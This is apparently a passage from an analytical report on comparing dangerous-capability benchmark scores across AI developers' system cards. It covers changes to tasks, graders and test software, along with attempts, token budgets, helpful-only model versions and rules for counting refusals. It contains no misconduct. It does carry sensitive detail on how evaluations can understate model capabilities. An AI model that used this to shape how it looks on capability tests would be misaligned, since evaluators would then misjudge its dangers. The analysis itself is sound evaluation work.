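The missing tasks could account for this rise. A rate of 82% on 39 tasks means solving about 32 of them. If the 35 tasks in the April run were all among those 39, Opus 4.5's earlier rate on those 35 would be about 91% if it had never solved the four tasks Anthropic dropped, and about 80% if it had always solved them. The published 89% is within that range. But Anthropic changed its grading at the same time, so the missing tasks may not be the cause.

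OpenAI's cards have a "Capture the Flag" test that resembles Cybench but uses different tasks. By July 2026 the original set had become too easy, so OpenAI replaced it with 63 public challenges that an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on these. That score is not comparable with a Cybench score or with a "Capture the Flag" score in an earlier OpenAI card. Choosing the challenges this way also puts GPT-5.3-Codex at a disadvantage. OpenAI dropped the test in September.

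Benchmarks also gain tasks over time. SEC-bench Pro, a public test of finding security flaws, now includes tasks on the Linux operating system. OpenAI has kept using the May 2026 version, which covers only the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. Another developer could run the current version and report a score under the same name that measures a partly different skill.

### Graders

A grader turns the model's output into a score. It can be a person, a short program or another AI model, and it can make mistakes even when the right answer is a fixed string of text. Before publishing its April 2026 Cybench results, Anthropic found that its grading had marked some successful submissions as failures. It warned that the corrected scores might not match earlier ones. The grading correction could also explain Opus 4.5's rise from 82% to 89%, and the published figures do not separate its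 effect from that of the change of tasks.

OpenAI changed how it scored two public cybersecurity benchmarks between July and September 2026. One was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model gets five attempts. In July, OpenAI counted the distinct signs the model showed across those attempts and divided by 16. In September, it did the same, except that a model that ran arbitrary code in any attempt got full marks for that flaw.

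Take a model that reaches that final stage but shows only 12 of the 16 signs on the way. Its score for the flaw is

12 ÷ 16 = 75% under the July rule, and 100% under the September rule.

The new rule is reasonable because it follows the benchmark's intended scoring and brings OpenAI's method closer to the public leaderboard's. OpenAI disclosed the change and thought that, together with new software, it raised scores slightly. But GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under the September rule, and a reader who compared that with a score from the July card would mistake some of the rule's effect for an improvement in the newer model.

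The change to SEC-bench Pro was larger. In this test, a model must produce a file or program that triggers a security flaw. In July OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader, which checks that the model has found the intended flaw by running its submission on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. OpenAI later concluded that this grader could not trace flaws to the right source files reliably enough, and that its errors limited how high models could score.

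For the September card, OpenAI had a second AI agent read through the first one's work and check whether repairing the relevant source files would stop the submission from working. This is probably a better grader, and OpenAI suggested it to the benchmark's maintainer. But until other developers adopt it, OpenAI's scores will not match results from the public version, even for the same model and the same flaws.

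### Software

The remaining difference is in the program that runs the test. It sends each question to the model, controls settings such as how long the model reasons, and reads the reply. Anthropic recently rewrote its program for VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings, and it published scores for two older models under both versions.

| Model | Old software | Updated software | Change |
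|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 | +0.03 |

Opus 5 was ahead under the old software and Mythos 5 is ahead under the new. Anthropic does not think the differences reflect any meaningful gap in the abilities that CB-1 covers and considers the two versions equivalent.

Sampling error gives a rough check on this. If Anthropic used all 322 questions, a score of about 0.57 has a standard error of

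√(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.028,

or nearly 3 points. For the difference between two such scores, the standard error is about 4 points and the 95% margin about 8. Every difference in the table is well within that margin, and so are the gaps between the two models in each column. The two changes also go in opposite directions, so there is no sign that the new software is generally easier or harder.

This check is slightly too lenient because it treats each score as if it came from a fresh sample of virology questions, whereas both versions presumably used the same ones. A stricter test would count how many answers changed. Opus 5's fall of 4 points is a net loss of about 13 correct answers. If 60 answers had changed at random in a single run, a net shift of up to 15 would be unremarkable, but if only 30 had changed, a shift above 11 would be surprising. Anthropic also averages its scores over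 repeated trials, which reduces the noise further. The published averages therefore cannot rule out a small real effect of the new software on Opus 5.

The software change hardly matters for Anthropic's own purpose, because its cut-off on VCT is the experts' average of 0.221 and both models score more than twice that under either version. It matters more to an outsider who wants to match an undisclosed model to the Claude model with the nearest score. A model that scored 0.59 would have matched Opus 5 under the old software and Mythos 5 under the new. Differences of a few points on VCT are too small to support such matching.

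Software can also prevent a model from taking part of a test properly. Some LABBench2 tasks supply a DNA sequence as a file, and the interface that Laurent and colleagues used for GPT-5.2 Pro did not accept the necessary file types. They warn that this made its score on those tasks artificially low. That score is therefore a poor measure of the model's ability in biology.

### Two virus-shell tests from one supplier

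Each case so far involves versions of one benchmark, but sometimes two tests share little more than a subject. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards describe different tests of AAV virus shells, although the headings are similar and OpenAI's September card credits the same supplier as Anthropic's, Dyno Therapeutics.

| | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with known results | 5,000 sequences | None for the tested sequences |
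| Sequences to predict | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Task | Predict how efficiently each shell packages DNA | Give the probability that each shell works |
| Metric | Spearman correlation | AUROC |
| Web search | Yes | No |

OpenAI's test provides 5,000 solved examples, so it is largely about finding a pattern in data. Anthropic's basic version provides no such examples and no specialised biological model, so it depends more on what the model being tested already knows about viruses and proteins. In other versions, Anthropic gives the model such a tool or lets it train one. A model could be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other.

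The metrics are also on different scales. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here the predicted order of the shells and the order measured in the laboratory. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. AUROC measures only how well the predicted scores separate working shells from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working shell has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives about 0.5.

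Suppose four shells rank A, B, C, D in the laboratory, and only A and B work. If a model predicts the order B, A, D, C, its AUROC is a perfect 1 because both working shells rank above both failures. But every shell is one place out of position, so the Spearman correlation is only 0.6. GPT-6 Astra's 0.528 on OpenAI's test is a fair result as a correlation, but would be hardly better than guessing as an AUROC.

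Even the verdicts are not comparable, because the two companies set different thresholds. Anthropic counts a model as notable if it beats a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did so. On OpenAI's test, Astra easily beat ESM-2's score of 0.288 but fell short of OpenAI's cut-off of 0.600. The published results don't show that Anthropic's model is better at designing virus shells, though an outsider who read only the two verdicts might think so.

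OpenAI's test may have changed. It had 1,000 sequences to predict in July and 1,100 in September. GPT-5.6 Sol has a score of 0.529 in both cards, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had tested it again on the larger set. OpenAI may have copied the old score, in which case Sol and Astra were not given exactly the same test.

### Running old models on the new edition

Developers need to change their tests to correct bad graders, replace questions that have become too easy and update software that no longer suits their models. They can keep scores comparable by running some older models on the new edition and publishing their scores on both editions, as Anthropic did with VCT. Readers can then see how much the change in the test affected the scores of the same models.

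This should take a developer little work, because it usually still has its old models. If OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score under both rules, readers would know what "slightly" meant. But two models are too few for a reliable conversion, particularly when one score rises and the other falls. A developer would do better to include weak, middling and strong models, since o1's and o3's scores fell by such different amounts when VCT's format changed.

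Outside testers can also publish a model's scores on both versions of a test. Laurent and colleagues did so for several models when they introduced LABBench2. SecureBio ran GPT-6 Astra on both VCT and its revised edition, VCT-v2, and it scored 57.8% and 57.7%. This is some evidence that old and new VCT scores are comparable, but results from one model are not enough to establish that the editions are equally hard for every model. SecureBio is well placed to test more models because few others have access to the questions.

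## Whether the models were tested under the same conditions

Two developers can use the same questions and grading and still publish scores that are not comparable, because one gave its model more time, better tools or more attempts. Testers make at least six such choices, which together are called elicitation.

| Part of elicitation | What the testers choose | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
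| Reasoning effort | How long the model thinks before it answers | More effort raises it, mostly on hard problems |
| Prompt | Instructions, hints and examples | Hints raise it; confusing instructions lower it |
| Tools and web access | Search, code execution, specialist programs | Tools raise it if the task needs them or the answer is online |
| Agent software | The program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results | Either direction, depending on the model |
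| Attempts | The number of tries, and whether one success is enough | Counting any success raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Token and time budget | How much the model can read and write, or how long it can run, before the test stops | A larger budget usually raises it, by very different amounts on different tests |

The difficulty of a benchmark can depend on the prompt. CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into flawed web applications, offers two prompts. One gives the model only a general description of its goal, and the other describes the flaw it should exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports results for the first prompt, and OpenAI also withheld the applications' source code. A developer that used the second prompt would probably report a higher score under the same benchmark name.

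Differences in tools are also easy to overlook. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on the text-only questions in VCT through the company's programming interface and 71% in its web product. xAI did not explain the gap, though search tools in the web product are a likely cause. On BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the web product scored slightly lower, at 44% against 47%. An outsider matching Grok 4 to another model by VCT score must therefore choose between two figures 11 points apart.

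### One attempt or ten

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* tries "pass@*k*". The formula works for a single task, but a system card usually gives an average over many tasks, which is not enough to convert between single-try scores and pass@*k*. Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks on an average try. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 99.9% of them at least once in ten tries. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, ten tries will still give 50%. If its chance is 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the others, the result is about 83%.

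A model that averages *m* at one attempt can have any pass@*k* score between *m* and 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. For most scores in the middle of the scale, that range is too wide to be useful.

The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test new models, published the figures needed to see this on Cybench. As US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report, the American institute ran OpenAI's o1 ten times on each of the 40 tasks. o1 solved 34.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 45.0% at least once in ten. If its chances had been equal on every task, the second figure would have been

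1 − (1 − 0.345)^10 ≈ 98.5%.

The real gain was much smaller because o1 got the same result on every attempt at most tasks. It solved 13 tasks on all ten attempts and 22 on none, so extra attempts could help on only the other five.

Changing the number of attempts can also change how models rank. In the same tests, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview with one attempt, 26.2% to 25.8%, and lost with ten, 32.5% to 35.0%. Both differences are well within the margin of error, but an outsider who matched models by nearest score could easily pick a different match depending on the number of attempts.

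Developers have reported Cybench under several rules, or without saying which rule they used.

| Tester and model | Cybench score | Attempts behind the score | Published limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, o1, December 2024 | 34.5% | Average of ten | 100 messages |
| US AISI, o1, December 2024 | 45.0% | At least one success in ten | 100 messages |
| xAI, Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | Not stated | None |
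| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 82% | Average for one attempt | None |

Grok 4's score is higher than o1's first score and slightly lower than o1's second. xAI called its figure an "unguided success rate", which means the model worked without the hints Cybench can supply for each step, but the term doesn't specify how many tries Grok 4 had.

Anthropic used two scoring rules in one chapter. Its charts for a wider set of security challenges, which include the Cybench tasks, count a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, but the separate Cybench score is the average success rate for one attempt. An average of 82% could correspond to anything from 82% to nearly 100% under the 30-attempt rule. Claude Mythos Preview scores 100% under either rule because it solved every task on every attempt.

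OpenAI changes the rule to suit the test. For CVE-Bench it averages three single attempts, because it wants to measure consistency and because an attacker who keeps failing is easier to detect. For its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to break into, one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. A model with only a 5% chance per attempt would pass such a scenario more often than not:

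1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%.

This may be why results on one scenario, which involves getting past a firewall, went from pass to fail to pass to fail over four successive OpenAI models.

It is reasonable to score a model either by whether any of several attempts succeeds or by its average success rate on a single attempt. The first rule fits an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked and can safely try again, since that attacker needs only one success. But a reader who compares scores from the two rules directly will overrate the model that had more tries.

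### Token budgets

A model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, and most tests of AI agents stop after a fixed number of tokens, messages or minutes. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), has studied how much this limit affects results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments in which it and the security company Irregular ran their private tests with much higher token limits than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious limit to choose.

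Many attackers could afford these budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

The effect can also be expressed as a change in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. Giving an older and a newer model the same small budget is therefore somewhat unfair to the newer one, because it hides more of what that model can do.

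A larger budget affects scores on other kinds of test differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets well above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain from the normal budget to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
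|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

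The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The two software benchmarks may have gained little because their usual budgets were already large. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are both question-and-answer tests, like VCT and ProtocolQA, but a large budget made a big difference on one and almost none on the other. It is therefore not safe to assume that budget has little effect on biology tests like VCT and ProtocolQA just because they don't involve hacking.

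Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from letting the models submit more than one answer. Resubmitting raised scores by 9 points when the models got no feedback and by 25 when the software marked each answer right or wrong. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, many of which a model with that feedback could have answered by elimination. A card that reports "multiple attempts" should therefore also state what feedback the model received between attempts.

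### Agent software

The evidence on agent software is more mixed. METR (2024), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested this early with versions of GPT-4 and found that OpenAI's further training of the raw model added 26 percentage points on a set of agent tasks. METR's improvements to the prompts, tools and choice of actions added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. But two ready-made agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so the choice of software could evidently lower a score more easily than raise it.

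*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) later found larger effects when it tested five models with three agent programs on GAIA, a test of general office and research tasks. On the harder questions, the choice of program changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a technical fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14. The program with which Opus scored lowest also had different tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than the program itself.

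Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their software, but the results did not support this. Programs that made the model plan first helped the Claude models on harder questions but did not generally help the others. Testing every model with the same program is therefore not neutral either. The American institute gave the same warning about its own comparisons with o1.

By contrast, METR (2026) more recently found that Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, were not significantly better than METR's general-purpose agent programs. Claude Code beat METR's program in 50.7% of resampled results for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed the model's time horizon.

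*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of agent program changed pass rates by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Two programs might therefore seem equally good when the token budget is large, but under a small budget the one that uses more tokens would run out first, and its model would look weaker.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much the test setup can change current models' scores. It measures reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, Mowshowitz quoted results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. He gave Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%. Astra is 21 points ahead of Fable if its adapted-setup score is used, but about 9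 points behind when both are tested on the standard setup.

### Small differences in combination

Differences in elicitation can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate this by treating each part of a test's setup as keeping some fraction of the model's full performance. If nine parts each keep 95%, the whole test keeps

0.95^9 ≈ 63%,

and if each keeps 90%, it keeps only 39%. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they usually are not, since a longer budget may make up for a poor prompt. Their worked example, which arrives at 12%, is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of its steps also change the model. It shows how modest losses could compound but doesn't measure how much any real test lost.

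The same paper has firmer evidence on how studies report their test conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of academic papers that tested language models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether the testers had turned reasoning on. An outsider who turns to academic papers because a system card is vague may find even less detail there.

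### What developers disclose

OpenAI says in its August 2026 card that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". It later describes the results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". These statements are compatible because maximum effort gives the highest score among the reasoning settings that OpenAI offers, but better prompts, longer runs or further training might raise it. OpenAI repeated the lower-bound warning for GPT-6 Astra.

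The reasoning effort setting also varies within the card. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest setting because that is how most people use the models. The card's safety and capability results therefore come from quite different conditions.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested the best-performing versions of the model with and without extended thinking, and usually reported the highest score on each dangerous-capability test. It listed the security tools available to the model, including a code editor, terminals and programs for taking software apart. It found no sign that refusals had reduced the cyber scores, but did not give a token or message limit for the cyber tests.

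xAI disclosed less about Grok 4. It named the open-source framework that it used for Cybench and said that it had removed the model's safeguards for capability tests, but gave neither an attempt count nor a budget.

The American institute's report on o1 is more useful for repeating the work because it gives the number of attempts, the message limit, the tools, the time limit on each command and the randomness setting. None of the developers' cards that outside reviewers examined in 2025 gave full elicitation details. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. This would take almost no extra work, because evaluators must set those limits before running the test.

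### Comparing best efforts

A developer could reply that a fair comparison uses each developer's best effort rather than identical conditions. Thresholds concern what a model can do when skilled people use it, and its developer usually knows best how to get good results from it. If one model works well with a simple agent program and another needs a planner, using the same program for both would handicap one of them.

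This is a good reply when both efforts come close to the most that anyone could get from the model. Call that maximum the model's ceiling, *C*, and let *g* be the amount by which the published score falls short of it. For models A and B,

score of A − score of B = (*C*_A − *C*_B) − (*g*_A − *g*_B).

If both shortfalls are near zero, the difference in scores is close to the difference in ceilings, even if the testers used different prompts and software. METR's comparison of agent programs gives some support for this, at least for two models on software tasks. The same is true if the shortfalls are large but equal, though an outsider could rarely know that they were.

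A comparison of two models' scores fails when one developer tried much harder or had a better method. Suppose models A and B could each score at most 60, but A's testers reach 58 and B's reach only 45. B will look 13 points weaker even though the models are equally capable. Starace points out that comparing one team's best agent program with another's mixes the quality of the programs with the quality of the models.

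Published curves of score against budget would help to tell these cases apart. McFadyen and colleagues look at how much a score rises over the last doubling of the budget and convert this to a rate per tenfold increase:

(score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a score curve as nearly flat when a tenfold increase in tokens adds less than 1 point. A model that scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million is still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so its best published score is not close to its ceiling. On AISI's cyber challenges, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

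A flat curve is inconclusive because a message limit, or a program that handles long records badly, can stop a model from using its remaining tokens. A steep curve is more informative because it shows that the score is too low. A low score matters most when an independent tester with a modest budget supplies B's public score and a developer using maximum effort supplies the scores for A's models. B will then tend to match a weaker model than it should, and the outsider will probably underestimate B's private results.

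## Which version of the model was tested, and how refusals are counted

Two developers who use the same questions under the same conditions may still test different kinds of model. A name such as "Claude Mythos 5.1" covers several versions, and one may answer a question about growing viruses while another refuses. The argument's third premise is that each score comes from the right version.

### Four versions under one name

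A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. A helpful-only version lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so testers use it to find out what the model can do. The final model has had that training and may itself refuse a request. The product is the final model plus classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and can block them before they reach the model.

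These categories overlap. Anthropic's helpful-only versions have come from earlier snapshots, and outside testers sometimes receive a nearly final model with its classifiers switched off.

For some tasks, the result can depend entirely on which version is tested. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a DNA screening test in which the helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", scored higher than any model the non-profit had tested before. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright. An outsider who saw only the refusal would learn nothing about the model's ability.

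The table shows which versions took the biology tests in some recent documents.

| Source and model | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for VCT and the other automated CB-1 tests; final model for the automated CB-2 tests |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Earlier helpful-only snapshot for several CB-1 scores; final model for the automated CB-2 tests |
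| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Ordinary model, which refuses some questions, for the High-level tests; ordinary and helpful-only versions for most Critical-level tests |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release checkpoint with classifiers off for the knowledge tests; helpful-only version for some agent tasks |

Anthropic's September card is inconsistent about which snapshot was tested. In its summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it explains that refusals tended to lower the CB-1 results, so several of those scores come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second statement is more detailed and probably correct. But Anthropic does not say which scores these are, so a reader cannot tell which snapshot got 0.58 on VCT.

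The June card for Mythos 5 is clearer about which version was tested. The VCT results come from the helpful-only snapshot, while the results of the private tests of RNA design and virus shells come from the final model. An outsider who uses Mythos 5 to relate VCT scores to RNA design scores is therefore pairing results from two versions. Anthropic expected the two versions to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but had not compared them directly.

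OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of how much two versions of a model can differ when refusals are not the main problem. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35 on predicting how mutations change a human protein. They scored 0.42 and 0.45, respectively, on predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. These gaps are too small to affect OpenAI's verdicts, but they can change a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.43 on the coronavirus test, above the ordinary Astra but below the helpful-only version.

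The helpful-only version is usually the right one for an outsider to test for danger levels, because developers want to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The product is the right one to test for how much help an ordinary customer could get.

### Three ways to count a refusal

If the tested version refuses some questions, its score depends on how the tester counts them. Let *N* be the number of questions, *c* the number the model answers correctly and *r* the number it refuses. Testers commonly use one of three rules.

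| Rule | Score | Assumption about the refused questions |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | *c*/*N* | The model would have got none of them right |
| Count refusals as right | (*c* + *r*)/*N* | The model would have got all of them right |
| Leave refusals out | *c*/(*N* − *r*) | The model would have done as well on them as on the rest |

The first and third rules correspond to accuracy and precision on LAB-Bench.

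OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge is a convenient example because it has only 60 questions. OpenAI wrote it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has not published it. The questions cover facts that people tend to learn only by working in a field or by trying a procedure themselves. GPT-6 Astra's published scores, 63.33% and 90.00%, imply that it got 38 questions right, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. The three rules then give

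38/60 ≈ 63.3%, (38 + 16)/60 = 90.0%, and 38/(60 − 16) ≈ 86.4%.

OpenAI publishes the first two figures for each of its four High-level biology tests but not the third. It can be calculated from them. If *a* is the score with refusals counted as wrong and *b* the score with refusals counted as right, the model refused a share *b* − *a* of the questions, and the third score is

*a* / (1 − (*b* − *a*)).

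For VCT this is 0.5578 / (1 − 0.0733) ≈ 0.602. The last two columns of the table are calculations of this kind and do not appear in OpenAI's card.

| Test | Refusals wrong (OpenAI) | Refusals right (OpenAI) | Share refused (calculated) | Refusals left out (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.78% | 63.11% | 7.3% | 60.2% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 4.0% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 26.7% | 86.4% |
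| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 15.0% | 57.0% |

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work. Astra's refusal rate was almost four times as high on TroubleshootingBench as on ProtocolQA, although the model has to repair a failed experiment in both. This may be partly because virologists helped write TroubleshootingBench, whereas ProtocolQA uses published protocols.

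The calculated figures assume that no refused answer earned a mark, which isn't always true. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, some responses included a refusal but then gave much of the answer anyway. On one protein-design task, every run included a refusal, yet the model still scored points. If two of Astra's 38 correct answers on tacit knowledge had come with a refusal, the true number of refusals would be 18, and the third score would be 36/42, or 85.7%. The error is small here but could be larger on long tasks, where a model can refuse one step and complete the next.

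### What the choice of rule does to a comparison

Counting refusals as right always gives the highest score, counting them as wrong gives the lowest, and leaving them out gives one in between. If refusal training didn't change what the model knows, its true score must lie between the lowest and the highest. For Astra, that range is about 7 points wide on VCT and almost 27 on tacit knowledge.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because it wants a cautious upper bound. That is sensible for a company deciding whether to apply safeguards, since it most wants to avoid underrating a dangerous model. On tacit knowledge, counting refusals this way moves Astra's score from below OpenAI's cut-off to above it.

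However, the upper bound can mislead when used to compare models, because it rises when a model refuses more, even if the model has learned nothing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. Its developer then trains it to refuse 20 of them, including 10 it had answered correctly. The score falls to 40% if refusals count as wrong, rises to 60% if they count as right, and stays at 50% (40/80) if they are left out.

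OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in some of the reported scores mostly to safety training. An outsider who read the adjusted scores as a measure of skill would have mistaken an increase in refusals for an increase in knowledge.

The rule for counting refusals also affects comparisons between companies. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on VCT. Astra is about 2 points behind it if refusals count as wrong, 2 points ahead if the tester leaves them out, and 5 points ahead if they count as right. All three gaps are within the test's margin of error, but if an outsider matched models by nearest score, the match would depend partly on the rule.

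SecureBio's own VCT score for Astra, 57.8%, excludes refusals, so it is best compared with the calculated 60.2% rather than with either score in OpenAI's table. The remaining difference of 2.4 points is unsurprising, since SecureBio used a pre-release checkpoint and ran the test separately. Comparing SecureBio's score with OpenAI's upper bound would give a gap of more than 5 points, which readers might wrongly attribute to SecureBio failing to elicit the model's full ability.

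### Tests that a model mostly refuses

Leaving refusals out works tolerably well when there are few of them, but SecureBio has published cases with a great many. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions modelled on VCT about especially worrying viruses, and more than half of a similar test on molecular biology. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the pathogen test, and GPT-5.5 refused only 0.1%. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions they answered.

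Opus 4's lead means very little. If it refused exactly 90% of the questions and got 70% of the rest right (the 70% is invented), it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97% had it answered them all. SecureBio puts a warning sign beside such results in its charts, but a reader who copied the scores into a spreadsheet would lose the warning.

Moderate refusal rates can also reverse a ranking. On World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of knowledge that only a few specialists have, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% when refusals were left out. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-5.4's score falls to about 48% and GPT-5.5's stays above 50%.

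The third rule's assumption can mislead because models don't refuse questions at random. LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its full set of benchmarks in September 2026. The model almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology, such as how viruses escape immunity, and never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as mice and zebrafish. It answered only 7 out of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark. When refusals follow this pattern, a score on the answered questions mostly reflects the harmless part of a test, but an outsider concerned with biological weapons wants to know how the model does on the rest.

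A fairer method is to compare all the models on the questions that the most cautious one answered. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, did this for Claude Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed on its own, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. This removes the advantage of skipping difficult questions, but it cannot show how Fable 5 would have done on the tasks it skipped.

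### What outsiders get when they test Fable

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example of a public product that differs from the model in the system card. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and computer security. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic generally ran its dangerous-capability tests on Mythos or a helpful-only version, but outsiders without special access can only run them on Fable.

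The model's handling of a flagged question depends on how the tester accesses it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its web and mobile apps automatically passed flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. The API, which most evaluators use, blocked the request instead, unless the tester had opted to allow a substitute model. One person running a benchmark on "Claude Fable 5" could therefore get a mix of two models' answers, while another running the same benchmark could get many blanks.

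Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, found so many refusals that it used Opus 4.8 to answer the questions Fable 5 refused. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names the four benchmarks where this mattered most, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA with the substitute and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions Opus 4.8 got right, which make up about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score.

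Vals AI's overall index hardly changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the mixture of models is easy to miss in an average over many subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its own index, on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, and on only 2% of a test of office work. Anthropic's statement that the switch happens in fewer than 5% of sessions may be accurate but still a poor guide to how often it happens on a biology benchmark.

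If *f* is the share of questions that the classifiers flag, the blended score is

(1 − *f*) × (first model's score on unflagged questions) + *f* × (substitute's score on flagged questions).

VCT would be an extreme case. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so *f* might be close to 1. Anthropic's June card gives VCT scores of 56% for Mythos 5 and 47% for Opus 4.8. An approved tester who ran VCT on the public Fable 5 with the substitute enabled might therefore get about 47%, or less if Opus 4.8's own filters intervened. That score would be reported as Fable 5's even though it measured Opus 4.8. Without the substitute, the three refusal rules would give roughly 0%, roughly 100% and a score based on hardly any questions.

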